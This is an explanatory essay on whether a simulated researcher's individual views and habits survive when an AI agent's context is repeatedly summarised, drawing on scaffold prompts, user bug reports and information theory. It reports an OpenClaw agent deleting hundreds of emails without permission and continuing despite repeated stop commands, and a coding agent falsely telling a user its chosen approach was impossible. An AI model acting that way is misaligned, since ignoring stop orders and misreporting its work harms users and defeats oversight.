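# Whether a simulated person's individual traits survive when an AI agent condenses its context

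## How long-running agents condense their history, and what makes a simulated person individual

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop so that it can work towards a goal in many steps, such as reading a file, running a command and using the result to choose what to do next. Most agents work as general assistants, but an agent can also simulate a particular individual. Developers give the model that person's writings, or train it on them, and instruct it to think and act as she would. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, and a run that lasts for days produces far more than that. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the program replaces the older part of the record with something shorter, most often a summary that a model writes, and then continues the run.

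A summary written to help an agent continue its work will probably keep the goal, the files and the next steps. It could leave out the simulated person's unusual opinions, how she ranks problems and how she approaches a question, all without disrupting the project. Nobody appears to have tested directly whether this happens to simulated individuals. Most of the evidence comes from related cases, such as ordinary coding agents, default assistants, and simulated survey respondents that answer questions but never do weeks of work.

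### The window and the scaffold

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments of roughly three to five characters in English. The context window is the limited number of tokens that a model can read at once. A model can use only the text in this window and what training has stored in its weights (the numbers that make up the network). According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, a documentation page for its Claude models, everything counts towards the limit, including standing instructions, messages, tool descriptions, tool results, and the model's own output, along with the reasoning it writes before it answers. The newest Claude models take 1 million tokens, or about 2,500 pages by the rule of thumb in Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* that 200,000 tokens is about 500 pages.

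The model keeps no record between requests. The scaffold, which is the program around the model, stores and manages its history, gives it tools and builds a new input for every request. The history is everything accumulated during a run: instructions, the agent's prose, its reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

An agent's history grows fast. In the test case used in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), a coding agent investigating a copy-and-paste fault nearly filled a window of 176,000 tokens before it had written any code for the fix. A bigger window only delays the point at which it fills. Models also get worse at using what is in the window as it fills, an effect known as context rot, so scaffolds tend to compact early. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default threshold of 150,000 tokens for models that can take several times as much.

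### One compaction event

Pi, an open-source coding agent, compacts its context in the common way. *How Compaction Works in Pi* (2026), by Earendil, the company that makes Pi, describes a single compaction in detail.

After each turn, Pi compares the length of the history with the context window and starts a compaction when the history is close to filling it. It also compacts in the middle of a turn if a request overflows the window, or whenever the user asks. Pi leaves roughly the latest 20,000 tokens (about 5 to 20 turns) as they are and summarizes everything older.

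Pi condenses the history in a separate conversation, where it instructs the model to act as a summariser and gives it the older turns as a transcript. Woolford and Suzuki note that the transcript leaves out the agent's reasoning. So if the agent is simulating someone, another assistant, possibly running on another model, writes the summary out of character from a record of that person's work. Anthropic's *Context editing* explains that the company's developer kit instead inserts the request for a summary into the running conversation as if the user had typed it. The model therefore normally writes the summary with the whole history, including the persona, still in its context window. This plausibly gives a more personal summary.

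The scaffold then replaces the condensed turns with the summary. Pi's next request contains the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tools, the summary, the recent turns it left unchanged, and the user's next message. Anthropic's kit replaces the entire history, including the recent turns. In its worked example, nearly 100,000 tokens shrink to two or three thousand.

After that the agent continues, with the summary as its history. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Slipstream*, give two reasons why this step is delicate. The summariser has to predict what the agent will need without seeing its later steps. And once the summary has replaced the history, every later step follows from it, so the agent's behaviour gives no independent sign that anything is missing. In one of their traces, a web-browsing agent looking for a first name had three candidates and had partly verified one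 of them, Tom. The summary listed the other two as awaiting verification, and the agent checked those but never returned to Tom, the right answer. Omissions made up roughly 90% of the failures that Chen and colleagues traced. These agents were looking for facts and fixing code, but a simulated person's opinion could be lost in the same way. The simulated person would have no sign that the opinion was missing and would hold whatever view then seemed reasonable.

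In a run of several weeks, this process repeats many times, and each summary after the first is based partly on the previous one.

### Rules, clearing and memory files

Model-written summaries are the most common kind of compaction, because a model can in principle identify a remark from Monday that still matters on Friday. Woolford and Suzuki describe this as selection by content. Mechanical compaction uses no model and selects by structure, applying the same fixed rule to every session to keep, shorten or drop entries according to their type and position. The rule therefore determines how much of an agent's voice remains. Woolford and Suzuki's tool, transparent-compact-pi, keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible prose word for word, cuts each tool call down to a signature, and drops tool outputs and reasoning. A popular alternative, pi-vcc, also works without a model, but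 keeps the agent's prose only from the most recent stretch of the compacted history.

Clearing tool outputs is a narrower operation. Anthropic's interface can delete the oldest tool results once the input passes 100,000 tokens, keeping the latest three and leaving a placeholder for each one deleted. The agent's own words remain. This looks nearly harmless for a simulated researcher, because it mostly removes file contents and search results, which she can usually fetch again. A companion setting deletes old reasoning, which could do more harm because the reasoning may be the only place where her way of thinking shows.

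An agent can also save notes in memory files outside the context window and load or search them later. Anthropic's system can warn the model before clearing starts so that it saves what it needs. Text in a file does not degrade, but it has no effect until something loads it, and an agent that does not know what it has lost has little reason to search for it.

All of these methods leave something that people can read and check for traces of the person, but OpenAI also offers a form of compaction that carries earlier state and reasoning forward in an encrypted item, which the company does not intend people to read. Someone could tell whether the item preserves a person's views only by watching what the agent does next.

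### Why anyone would simulate a researcher for weeks

Most agents have no personality that anyone needs to preserve. The clearest reason to care about preserving one comes from AI safety. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people should use a hypothetical model that can predict the world given any set of observations. It argues that having the model predict an AI system's output would be "highly unsafe", because the predicted AI may itself be unsafe. It proposes predicting the most useful *human* outputs instead, and the standard example is the results of humans doing AI safety research.

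*Project MIRI as a Service*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a rougher version of the idea. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.) The ideal is thousands of sped-up copies of productive researchers. In a more modest version that they could try immediately, developers would collect everything a researcher has written, train the best available model further on those texts (fine-tuning), and repeat the process when a better model comes out.

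Serious research takes weeks of reading and failed attempts, so a simulated researcher would have to compact its history many times while doing it. The case for trusting its results depends on its resemblance to a real researcher, who has a track record and whose colleagues have some idea of how she argues and where she tends to go wrong. If the simulation reasons as she does, its conclusions deserve about as much trust as hers. Otherwise, her name on the output gives readers little reason to trust it. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed testing the resemblance by giving the emulation and the researcher the same questions, checking how far their answers differ, and having the researcher rate the emulation.

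Where a good benchmark exists, automated research can be judged by its results, whoever the agent resembles, and compaction could remove every trace of personality without harm. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported on AI agents that devised training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, and scored the methods on public benchmarks. But those were failures that benchmarks already measure, and the three researchers write that it is hard to measure whether automating alignment research speeds up progress at all. Many research judgements have no benchmark, such as which question deserves the next month or whether an argument holds. For these, readers would have to rely on the agent's resemblance to the person it simulates. If the simulation reverted unnoticed to the default assistant after its fifth compaction, they would be getting an AI's judgement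 under a human's name, which *Conditioning Predictive Models* set out to avoid.

People have already run a simulated person for weeks, although not for safety research. Igor Kiriluk was a Russian scientist and transhumanist who died in 2022. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes an agent that friends built from his papers and private messages, with his mother's help. The agent ran for 22 days in February 2026, held more than 740 conversation sessions, and restarted itself every half hour to plan what to do next. Its source material, the "mindfile", came to about 3 million tokens, three times the largest Claude context window.

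### Dana

Dana, an invented AI safety researcher, will serve as an example. A simulation of her has spent two weeks studying whether training a model to admit the shortcuts it takes in coding tasks also makes it more honest in other settings.

Dana puts the probability at 10%, while most of her colleagues would say 60%. She cares more about when the training fails than about the size of its average effect, and would spend her budget in that order. She looks for counterexamples to a claim before she looks for support. In the first week, she considered using a second model to grade the answers for honesty, but rejected the plan because the two models had been trained on much the same data and the grader would probably miss the same lies.

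These details are individual-specific because a competent stranger could continue the project without knowing them. Task state, by contrast, is what anyone would need to continue the work: the goal, the progress so far, the files, the results and the next steps.

A simulation of "an AI safety researcher" in general would have none of the four. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, make the same distinction for simulated survey respondents. A coarse persona built from a few demographic facts represents a segment of the population, while a detailed one built from rich personal data represents one real individual. Researchers can combine individuals into a segment, but they can't recover the individuals from it. Likewise, if Dana's simulation ever decays into a generic good researcher, it should be impossible to recover her individual traits from what remains. Kinzinger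 and Hartmann also concede that no set of inputs fully captures a person, so Dana's simulation was already incomplete before the first compaction. How much more each compaction removes is an open question.

### Where the individual detail sits

Some of Dana's traits may be in the weights, either because the training data happened to include her papers or because developers fine-tuned the model on them. Compaction edits only text, so it leaves those traits intact, but they may not be enough to preserve the simulation. Anthropic has described language models as something like actors or authors who can simulate characters. On that view, the weights hold the ability to play Dana and many other people, and the text in the context window determines which of them the model plays. If that text no longer calls for Dana, the ability to play her is of little use. *Guardian Angel*, an essay about models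 that belong to a single user, argues that prompting a frozen model is not enough for this kind of simulation and proposes that the weights keep learning during use. Compaction would then be unable to remove what Dana concluded last Tuesday, but none of the scaffolds described above works that way.

More of her will be in a persona document, the fixed description or source material that the model receives at the start. *Sideloading* (2024) describes how Alexey Turchin divides this material in his model of himself: core facts go into the main prompt, long-term memories into a searchable store, and chat logs into a separate file that conveys style. Whether compaction can alter or remove a persona document depends on where the scaffold puts it.

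In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, what survives compaction depends on where the text is stored. The system prompt is not part of the history, so compaction leaves it unchanged. Claude Code also rereads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, from disk after every compaction if it is at the root of the project. According to Anthropic, a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder enters the history when the agent first works there, and compaction then summarises it away until the agent reads something in that folder again. "Skills", packaged instructions that the agent loads when needed, return with only their first 5,000 tokens. Turchin's file of core facts ran to about 300,000 tokens, so less than 2% of it would return if it were stored as a skill. Even less of an ordinary file might survive. Anthropic's *Context window* explains that Claude Code rereads up to five files after compacting,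 choosing the most recently modified, and restores only the path of any file over 5,000 tokens. A long persona document that nobody has edited for two weeks would rank low on recency and exceed the token limit.

The easiest mistake would be to paste Dana's document into the first message. Pi soon condenses that message along with other older ones, and Anthropic's kit condenses it with the rest of the history.

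Other products keep identity apart by design. Cloudflare lets developers put an agent's identity and personality into a read-only block of the system prompt, which the agent cannot modify. OpenClaw, another agent scaffold, has a file named SOUL.md for tone and opinions and, according to OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide*, inserts it into normal sessions. But the template for that file tells the agent that it is "yours to evolve", as OpenClaw puts it. A document that compaction never touches can still drift if the agent rewrites it. (SOUL.md gives an assistant some character. It is not meant to reproduce a real person.)

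Even a perfectly protected document describes the person only as he was on day one. According to a system overview that Claude Code wrote for the makers of the Kiriluk agent, they ran into this problem early. Someone would tell the simulation that one of his articles had come out months ago. He would acknowledge it, but in later conversations he would again say that he should finish the article, because the mindfile had not changed. To fix this, the makers added a second file that loads before the mindfile, overrides it and is updated after every conversation. Even so, the post's human author reports that the simulation often forgets things.

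Compaction can directly affect views that form during the run, because only the history records them. Suppose Dana's persona document includes an old essay in which she puts her credence at 30%, and two failed experiments in the first week lower it to 10%. If a summary drops the 10% and the scaffold then reloads the essay, the simulation goes back to 30%, which was once Dana's opinion. A tester who compared the simulation with its persona document would find that they match. Her rejection of the second model as a grader is even more vulnerable, because the persona document contains no earlier view on that question.

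The last and most fragile place is the agent's own prose and reasoning, where habits show without anyone stating them. Dana's history contains forty or so occasions on which she looked for counterexamples first, but no statement that she does this. A summariser would have to spot the pattern, decide that it mattered, and put it into words. A mechanical rule that keeps visible prose would save many of the instances without interpreting them, but habits that show only in the reasoning would mostly be lost, because reasoning is often removed first. Older Claude models drop it from earlier turns automatically, while newer ones keep it by default, at least until something compacts it.

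In Woolford and Suzuki's test case, an ordinary coding agent chose a way to solve the task but stated the choice only in its reasoning. Compaction removed that reasoning. The agent then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the approach it had chosen earlier was impossible.

What compaction can affect is not necessarily lost. If Dana's persona document contains enough of her papers, a capable model might start looking for counterexamples again from those alone. But it could recover her reason for rejecting the grader only by thinking of it again.

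### Two summaries of the same fortnight

Here is a summary of the simulated Dana's first two weeks that keeps only the task state:

> The goal is to find out whether training a model to admit shortcuts in coding makes it more honest in other settings. The training runs are finished, the results are in the shared folder, and the introduction is drafted. So far the effect appears in three of five settings. The last two don't have a grading method yet. The next steps are to choose a method, grade those two settings, estimate the average effect, and write up the results.

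And here is what a second summary might add:

> I think there is a 10% chance that the effect carries over in general, down from 30% after two early failures. Most colleagues would say 60%. I care more about when it fails than about the average, so the two unclear settings come first. I try to break a claim before I support it. I wouldn't use a second model as the grader, because it learned from much the same data and would probably miss the same lies.

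An agent that resumes from the first summary needs a grading method, and a second model is the easy, obvious choice. The agent will probably use one, compute the average, and write a decent paper. That paper would use a method Dana had rejected and answer the question she cared less about, though a reviewer might find nothing wrong with it.

The additions come to fewer than eighty words, so they would easily fit in a summary of two or three thousand tokens. The summariser leaves them out because they mostly don't matter for finishing the task. Even if they were included, the sentence about breaking claims only describes a habit, and a model that reads it may not act on it when Dana would have. These four traits were also picked because they fit into a paragraph, and the real Dana would have hundreds.

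## What deployed scaffolds ask a summary to keep, and what users report losing

The summary that kept only Dana's task state is invented, but it comes close to what real scaffolds request. Several developers publish their summariser prompts, which show what they thought an agent would need after a compaction. Users describe in bug reports and blog posts what they think was lost. Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary coding agents, and none of it concerns a simulated person.

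### Prompts written for a change of shift

Pi's *Compaction Reference* contains the template that Pi's summariser fills in. The template has six headings: goal, constraints and preferences, progress, key decisions, next steps, and critical context. Progress is a checklist sorted into done, in progress and blocked. Each key decision comes with a rationale, and critical context means "data needed to continue". Earendil compares the ideal result to the briefing that one shift gives the next. That suits a coding agent well. A nurse starting a night shift can work from a briefing on which patients are waiting for which results because she brings her own judgement, but Dana's simulation has only the judgement it gets from its weights and the text in its window.

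OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, uses a looser prompt. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) reproduce it in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The summary should cover what the agent has done, what it is doing now, which files it is changing and what comes next. It should also include two items that go beyond the state of the work: user requests, constraints or preferences "that should persist", and "important technical decisions and why they were made".

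In *RECAP*, Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026) train a small model to compact its own history. RECAP is a research method, not a deployed scaffold, but its prompt is a common type. The agent must write "a handoff summary for another agent", covering progress, key decisions, constraints, observations and remaining work. The published code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, contains an almost identically worded prompt, except that it lists user preferences where RECAP's lists observations.

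Codex doesn't use that prompt with OpenAI's own models, though. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Context Compaction* that OpenAI's servers do the compacting for those models and that Codex ignores any compaction prompt the user has written. The result is the encrypted item described earlier, so users can neither influence what the servers keep nor read it.

According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, Claude Code's summary contains the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, files with important snippets of code, errors and their fixes, pending tasks, and current work. The default summary prompt in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models, covers the task overview, current state, important discoveries, next steps and "context to preserve", according to Inspect's documentation.

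| Scaffold | Does the prompt or description mention reasons for decisions? | Does it mention outlook, confidence or method? | Does the summariser see the agent's reasoning? | What stays or returns unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pi | Yes | No | No | System prompt, tools, standing instruction files, roughly the last 20,000 tokens |
| OpenCode, as Salle and colleagues ran it | Yes, for technical decisions | No | Yes, by default | System prompt |
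| RECAP | Decisions, but no reasons | No | Only what the agent wrote openly, since separate reasoning was off | Task prompt and the last step |
| Inspect | No | No | Unspecified | System prompt and the original input |
| Claude Code | No | No | Unspecified, but reasoning is gone afterwards | System prompt, main CLAUDE.md, saved notes, recent messages, some recent files |

### Where Dana would fit

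None of these scaffolds includes an instruction to record how the agent sees the problem, how sure it is of its conclusions, or how it likes to work, which is a sensible omission for coding. A summariser can still include these things unprompted, especially under a heading as loose as "context to preserve", so the prompt alone doesn't determine what a summary will contain. But the prompt does indicate what counts as relevant, and some of the four traits that make Dana recognisable would be much more likely to survive under Pi's template than others.

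Dana's rejection of the second model as a grader would clearly go under key decisions, where the template also has room for her rationale. Her plan to start with the two unclear settings would probably appear under next steps, but without the preference behind it. An agent that later had to rearrange those steps would have no record that she cares more about failures than about the average. Her 10% estimate has no heading of its own. The summariser could put it under critical context as data needed to continue, but might leave it out because the remaining tests can go ahead without it. A checklist is also poorly suited to recording a belief she only half holds. No heading would prompt the summariser to notice that she looks for counterexamples first.

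The "preferences" these prompts ask a summary to keep are the user's. Pi's template describes them as requirements "mentioned by user", and OpenCode's prompt asks for *user* preferences. In a simulation, Dana speaks as the agent, and the user is whoever set her the project. A summariser that follows the instruction literally will keep the preferences of the person who commissioned the study and leave out those of Dana, who is conducting it.

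Pi leaves reasoning blocks out of the text it summarises, so even the decision about the grader reaches the summary only if the simulation stated it outside those blocks. There are decent engineering reasons for this. Model providers often return only a summary of the real reasoning, and old reasoning is often no longer in the window, so including it could make the summary request longer than the history being shortened. Pi also cuts each tool result to 2,000 characters before summarising, which matters less here.

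The material that scaffolds reload unchanged partly makes up for this. Besides the system prompt and the files it reloads, Claude Code has auto memory, a store of notes that the model writes to itself and can change during the run. The scaffold reads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes back from disk after every compaction. Dana's 10% would easily fit. But Anthropic lists build commands, patterns and mistakes to avoid as typical contents, so an agent following those examples would have little reason to record its opinions there. Before compacting, Inspect can warn a model to save important material to memory files, and it suggests key decisions, discoveries, file paths and next steps. Notes written to either scaffold's guidance are therefore likely to omit much the same things as the summary.

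Scaffolds also differ in how they present the agent's past to it. RECAP introduces the summary as the work of "another agent", with a request that the model use it in its own analysis. A simulated Dana who reads that "the other agent" puts the chance at 10% could reasonably treat the number as a colleague's opinion and form a new one. Claude Code does nearly the opposite. In a session that Woolford and Suzuki observed in November 2026, its message after compaction included a warning that the summary might be out of date, the location of the full transcript, and a request to continue "as if the break never happened". This seems better for preserving a character, but it could also make her too trusting of a summary that misrepresents her.

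Developers can change most of these prompts. Pi accepts instructions with a manual compaction and lets an extension replace the summary, and Inspect accepts a custom prompt. In Claude Code, a user can type what the next summary should focus on, and the summary keeps that "instead of what the automatic pass guesses is important", according to Anthropic. This is awkward for a simulation that runs unattended for weeks, because someone has to be there to type it. Vaughan's sample prompt for Codex, an example of what people tend to write when they have the choice, covers the current task, modified files, decisions with their rationale, blockers and next steps, and addresses the summary to "another AI engineer". Anyone who wanted the summary to keep Dana would have to say so explicitly.

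### What users complain about

Woolford and Suzuki collected complaints about coding agents after compaction and found the same few recurring. Agents drift from earlier plans, revive approaches that they or the user had rejected, redo finished work, stop following standing instructions, and act on plans before getting approval. They also confuse who said what and lose the tone they had established. Often the agent still has its plan, instructions and files but treats them differently, reopening a settled question or taking a tentative claim as certain.

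If Dana's simulation picked the second model as a grader after all, that would be a revived approach. The complaint about tone comes closest to the question of personality. Woolford and Suzuki cite a post on the programmers' site DEV Community by Tom Lee, who wrote in its title that compaction "kills your agent's personality", and another by the blogger Kawin Ethayarajh, who wrote that "the new Claude is not the old Claude". Both posts are about assistants. An assistant that becomes blander after a compaction has lost a manner it picked up in the conversation. That is a much smaller loss than a particular researcher's judgement, although the same process could plausibly remove both.

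Woolford and Suzuki cite nine reports for their list of complaints. Seven are issues that users opened against Claude Code on GitHub, a code-sharing site, between July 2025 and March 2026, and the other two are blog posts. The reports can't give a failure rate, because people open issues when something has gone wrong, not when a compaction goes smoothly. They also come mostly from one product.

The users also couldn't compare what the agent did after a compaction with how the same session would have continued without one. Context rot has probably set in by the time automatic compaction happens, so an agent that redoes finished work afterward might have done so anyway. Claude Code also displays a notice when it has compacted, which makes compaction the obvious thing to blame for whatever goes wrong next.

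Some of the faults may have little to do with the summary. One of the seven issues, from November 2025, raises the possibility that Claude Code was inserting the user's messages as system reminders after compaction. If so, the agent would confuse who said what even with a perfect summary, because the scaffold had mislabelled the speakers. Another, from July 2025, is titled "/compact causes Claude Code to ignore CLAUDE.md". Claude Code now reloads the main CLAUDE.md file after every compaction, but the title doesn't show whether it failed to do so then or reloaded the file and the agent ignored it. If the agent ignored a reloaded file, reloading Dana's persona document might not protect her traits either.

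The software also changed during this period. The issues that give a version number range from 2.0.22 to 2.1.63, and Woolford and Suzuki observed version 2.1.326 in November 2026. Models and summarisation prompts may have changed too, and longer sessions tend to involve harder tasks as well as more compactions. Users' accounts can't separate these influences. Woolford and Suzuki know of no controlled study of such changes before their own, which restarted one coding session many times under different compaction methods.

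The same difficulty arises in a report from outside coding, the closest of these cases to a sustained simulation. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a thriller played with Claude models in a single conversation of more than 6,000 messages, which the app compacted at least six times in under two months. After a compaction on 29 September, Claude Opus 5.5 picked up the scene but lacked events from a few scenes earlier, and it filled one gap with a wrong guess. The model could see only a brief summary and its own notes, so EshAlora had to retell the important events.

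The same kind of guess would be a worry for Dana. A model playing a character doesn't stop when it lacks a fact about the character's past, and the fact it invents can look just like a remembered one. But the missing material here was story events, and losing those is different from a change in how a character thinks. Compaction also wasn't the only obstacle to recovering them. By EshAlora's account, the transcript of the older part of the chat did not survive compaction, but a safety filter had also flagged the chat, and when the model tried to look up the older text there, it reported getting only "content redacted".

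### The deleted emails

In the best-known incident, in February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it, "don't action until I tell you to". She wrote that this had worked on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and "during the compaction, it lost my original instruction" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

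The screenshots she posted show her asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters, but it kept running commands. One command included a comment about trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't already on its "keep list". She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. By the time she had shut down the processes, hundreds of emails were gone, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

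If Yue's explanation is right, this is the pattern we would expect from the prompts. The agent still had its goal of clearing the inbox, a cut-off date and a list of emails to keep, but it had lost a condition on how to do the work. Salle and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in real coding sessions, where summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as they dropped specifications of what to build. Dana's habit of trying to break a claim before supporting it also governs how the work gets done, but unlike Yue's instruction, it is never given as an order, so a summary is probably even less likely to keep it.

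The deletions and Yue's attempts to stop them are well documented, but the claim that compaction caused the deletions is her own diagnosis. A lost instruction would explain why the agent started without permission, but not why it continued after she told it to stop. Her messages arrived while it was already deleting, presumably after the compaction. The scaffold may have held them back until the agent finished its current round of commands, or the agent may have received them and ignored them.

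Yue was less certain when someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had already deleted all the ones she could find, and added, "Maybe I missed something, that's the part I haven't figured out yet." The agent later admitted that it had broken her rule, but this is weak evidence because an assistant usually agrees with an angry user, whether or not it remembers the original instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* sensibly keeps "reportedly" in its title. Confirming her diagnosis would require the text in the agent's context window after compaction, and ideally a second run from the same point with the instruction still there.

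Yue found out within minutes because her emails were disappearing. If a compaction had moved Dana's estimate from 10% back to 30%, the simulation would have kept producing competent work, with nothing to alert the user. Users are more likely to report losses with visible effects, so the scarcity of complaints about lost beliefs is weak evidence that agents keep them.

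## What theory and transmission-chain experiments say about repeated summaries

We can't tell from users' complaints how much of a person a compaction removes. Part of the answer follows from what a summary is, whichever model writes it. For the rest, we can look to transmission-chain experiments, which date back to the 1930s. In these, a text is passed along a line of people, and researchers now run them with language models too. None of these chains carried a simulated individual through weeks of work, so they apply to Dana only by analogy.

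### Two histories with the same summary

*KVMEM* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a memory system for long-running agents, gives the basic argument. Because a summary leaves things out, two different histories can have the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each history, a model that has only the summary receives the same input in both cases, so it can't determine which answer is right, however capable it is.

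A more conventional colleague might have run Dana's project with the same files and results, but put the chance that the effect carries over at 60% and seen nothing wrong with using a second model as the grader. The task-only summary of Dana's fortnight would describe the colleague's equally well, so an agent resuming from it couldn't tell which of the two it was continuing. A persona document would supply the name, but not what that person concluded last week.

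Chai and colleagues conclude that a lossy summary can't be guaranteed to keep what later steps need unless the summariser knows in advance what that will be. The argument doesn't establish which differences will disappear, because that depends on the summariser. Some losses may be harmless, as when two histories that differ only in the order of two file reads share a summary.

### Why a later summary can't restore what an earlier one dropped

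In a long run, the scaffold summarises a history that already contains a summary. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, limits what can come out of such a chain. Let P stand for whatever distinguishes Dana from other people who could do the same work, H for the history, and S₁, S₂ and so on for the successive summaries. The mutual information I(P; H) measures, in bits, how much reading H reduces a reader's uncertainty about P. If each summary depends only on the text just before it, then

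I(P; H) ≥ I(P; S₁) ≥ I(P; S₂) ≥ …

The second summary can't contain more information about Dana than the first. The agent's work between compactions doesn't add any, because it is based on the first summary. If that summary omits her objection to the grader, the agent's later work can include it only by coincidence.

The inequality still allows a summary to lose nothing, though. A summariser that copies her 10% word for word keeps all the information about it, and could do so a hundred times in a row. The inequality therefore limits how much information can survive but doesn't imply any particular rate of decay.

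It also rules out recovery only when the original is gone. If the scaffold reloads Dana's persona document, or keeps the full log where the agent can search it, later steps can get information about her that didn't pass through the summaries. They can also draw on whatever the model's weights contain about her.

*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the inequality that compares two starting points. Summarisers are partly random, so Dana's history and her colleague's would each lead to a range of possible summaries. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two ranges are, and putting both through the same rewriting step can never increase it. The two simulations therefore cannot become more different, but they need not end up the same, because a rewriting process can have several separate end points.

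In practice, the loss can be fast. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a paper on relays between agents, cites work by Ao and colleagues on pipelines in which each stage delegates to the next. They derived limits of this kind for these pipelines and saw accuracy collapse within five stages.

### How long a summary has to be

In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) ask how long a summary must be to answer later questions. They treat compaction as a game. An adversary chooses the contents of the history, which is a set of separate items such as error messages and design decisions. The player must shrink these items to fit a budget before seeing the question, and then scores between 0 and 1 depending on how well the remaining text answers it.

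In the Context Selection Game, the player can only choose which items to keep, as a scaffold does when it clears old tool outputs. In the Context Generation Game, the player can write any message that fits the budget, as a model does when it summarises.

The main theorem ties the Generation Game to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science. In this problem, Alice knows the history and Bob knows the question. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing the question, and Bob has to answer it from that message. The theorem states that the smallest summary that keeps the error below a given level is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do equally well. The short proof treats the summariser as Alice and the model that later reads the summary as Bob. Computer scientists have already worked out the minimum message length for many types of question,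 and those results now apply to compaction.

One discouraging result concerns an agent that has listed the software packages a project depends on. Someone may later ask whether any of them appears on a list of packages with known security holes. To guarantee a correct answer for every possible list of vulnerable packages, the agent's summary needs about as much space as the full list of dependencies. Questions like "what would Dana think of this?" are probably just as open-ended, so a short summary could record only a few of her answers and would have to rely on the model to infer the rest from those.

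Tirmazi and colleagues also prove that a written summary can take less space than a selection of the original items. Suppose a history contains some subset of 1,024 possible items, each 10 bits long, and the later question is which ones it contains. A written message can use one bit to mark whether each possible item is present, or 1,024 bits in all. A method that can only keep or drop items needs 10,240 bits, because it has to keep every item when all of them are present. In principle, this favours model-written summaries of a person. The sentence "I try to break a claim before I support it" can replace forty episodes that a keep-or-drop rule would have to store one by one.

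Real summarisers can preserve much less than is possible. In a case study, Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items into the context and told Anthropic's compaction endpoint that the only later questions would be whether particular items were among them. The answers to those questions were close to random guesses. A Bloom filter of the same size, a data structure designed to test whether an item is in a set, did much better. A control experiment showed that the compaction caused the errors. Dana's opinions are very different from a list of 15,000 items, so the result is weak evidence about how well they would survive. It does suggest that telling a summariser what will matter is not always enough.

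The theory covers only information, so a budget that is sufficient in theory may not be enough for an actual language model. It also covers only a single compaction, which Tirmazi and colleagues consider the most favourable case for the agent because each later compaction works on the output of earlier ones and can only discard more. They leave open how errors grow over many compactions.

### Which errors count

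The best short summary depends on which mistakes matter. Rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon, puts this in one formula:

R(D) = min I(H; S), over all ways of writing S for which the average of d(H, S) is at most D

Here d(H, S) is a penalty for what goes wrong when an agent works from the summary S instead of the history H. R(D) is the least information, in bits, that the summary must carry to keep the average penalty at or below D. The mathematics works for any penalty, so the choice of d determines what the best summary contains.

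If d counts only failures at the task, such as a wrong file path or a repeated experiment, the limited space should go to whatever prevents the most failures. The location of the results folder affects nearly every later step, so it should be kept. Dana's opinion that her colleagues are too optimistic might alter a step once a week, and the task would usually go fine without it, so it is among the first things to drop. If d also counted every answer that differs from the one Dana would have given, the same opinion would easily be worth the dozen words it takes up.

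No summariser calculates the distortion d. Pi's headings for goal, progress and next steps indicate only partly which losses should be penalised, and the model has to infer the rest.

The reasoning so far assumes that personal traits rarely alter the next step, which is doubtful for habits of reasoning. Tirmazi and colleagues describe an example session in which a user asks Codex to fix a type error in a Python file. After patching the file, the agent writes that it will verify the fix by running the tests, which the user hadn't asked for. The test output is so long that it triggers a compaction. The agent's habit of checking decided its next step, whereas an agent without the habit might have stopped at the patch and reported success.

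Dana's habit of looking for counterexamples has the same kind of effect, since it determines which experiment she runs next, perhaps several times a day. Whether a task-focused summariser would keep such a habit depends on how the penalty scores the step that the habit changes. Checking a patch prevents failures that any coding benchmark would count. Dana's interest in when the training fails leads to a different paper from the usual one, but that paper might not score any better under a task-based penalty. So a trait can constantly alter the next step and still incur little penalty when it is dropped. The summary hardly needs to mention the habit of running tests, because most coding agents run them anyway.

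### What fills the gaps

An agent that lacks a detail still has to act, so it does what its weights and the remaining text make likely. In Bayesian terms, it combines a prior (what it would expect before reading about the case) with the evidence in the summary. Its answer is the prior if the summary contains nothing on the question, and falls between the prior and Dana's view if the summary is vague ("has some doubts about the effect").

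The typical behavior a model falls back on depends on the text that remains in its context. With Dana's persona document loaded, the model would fall back on behavior typical of Dana. With only a job title, it would fall back on that of an average safety researcher, and with neither, on that of the default assistant.

A made-up example shows how small errors of this kind could add up. Suppose that on some question Dana's credence is 0.15, the typical credence is 0.50, and each pass through a summary keeps 80% of her deviation from the typical. All three numbers are assumptions, not measurements. She starts 0.35 below the typical value. One pass leaves 0.28 of that, which puts her at 0.22. After n passes her credence is

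0.50 − 0.35 × 0.8ⁿ

or about 0.28 after two passes, 0.39 after five and 0.46 after ten. Each summary could pass for a fair paraphrase of the one before, yet after five of them a firm sceptic has become someone who leans slightly towards no.

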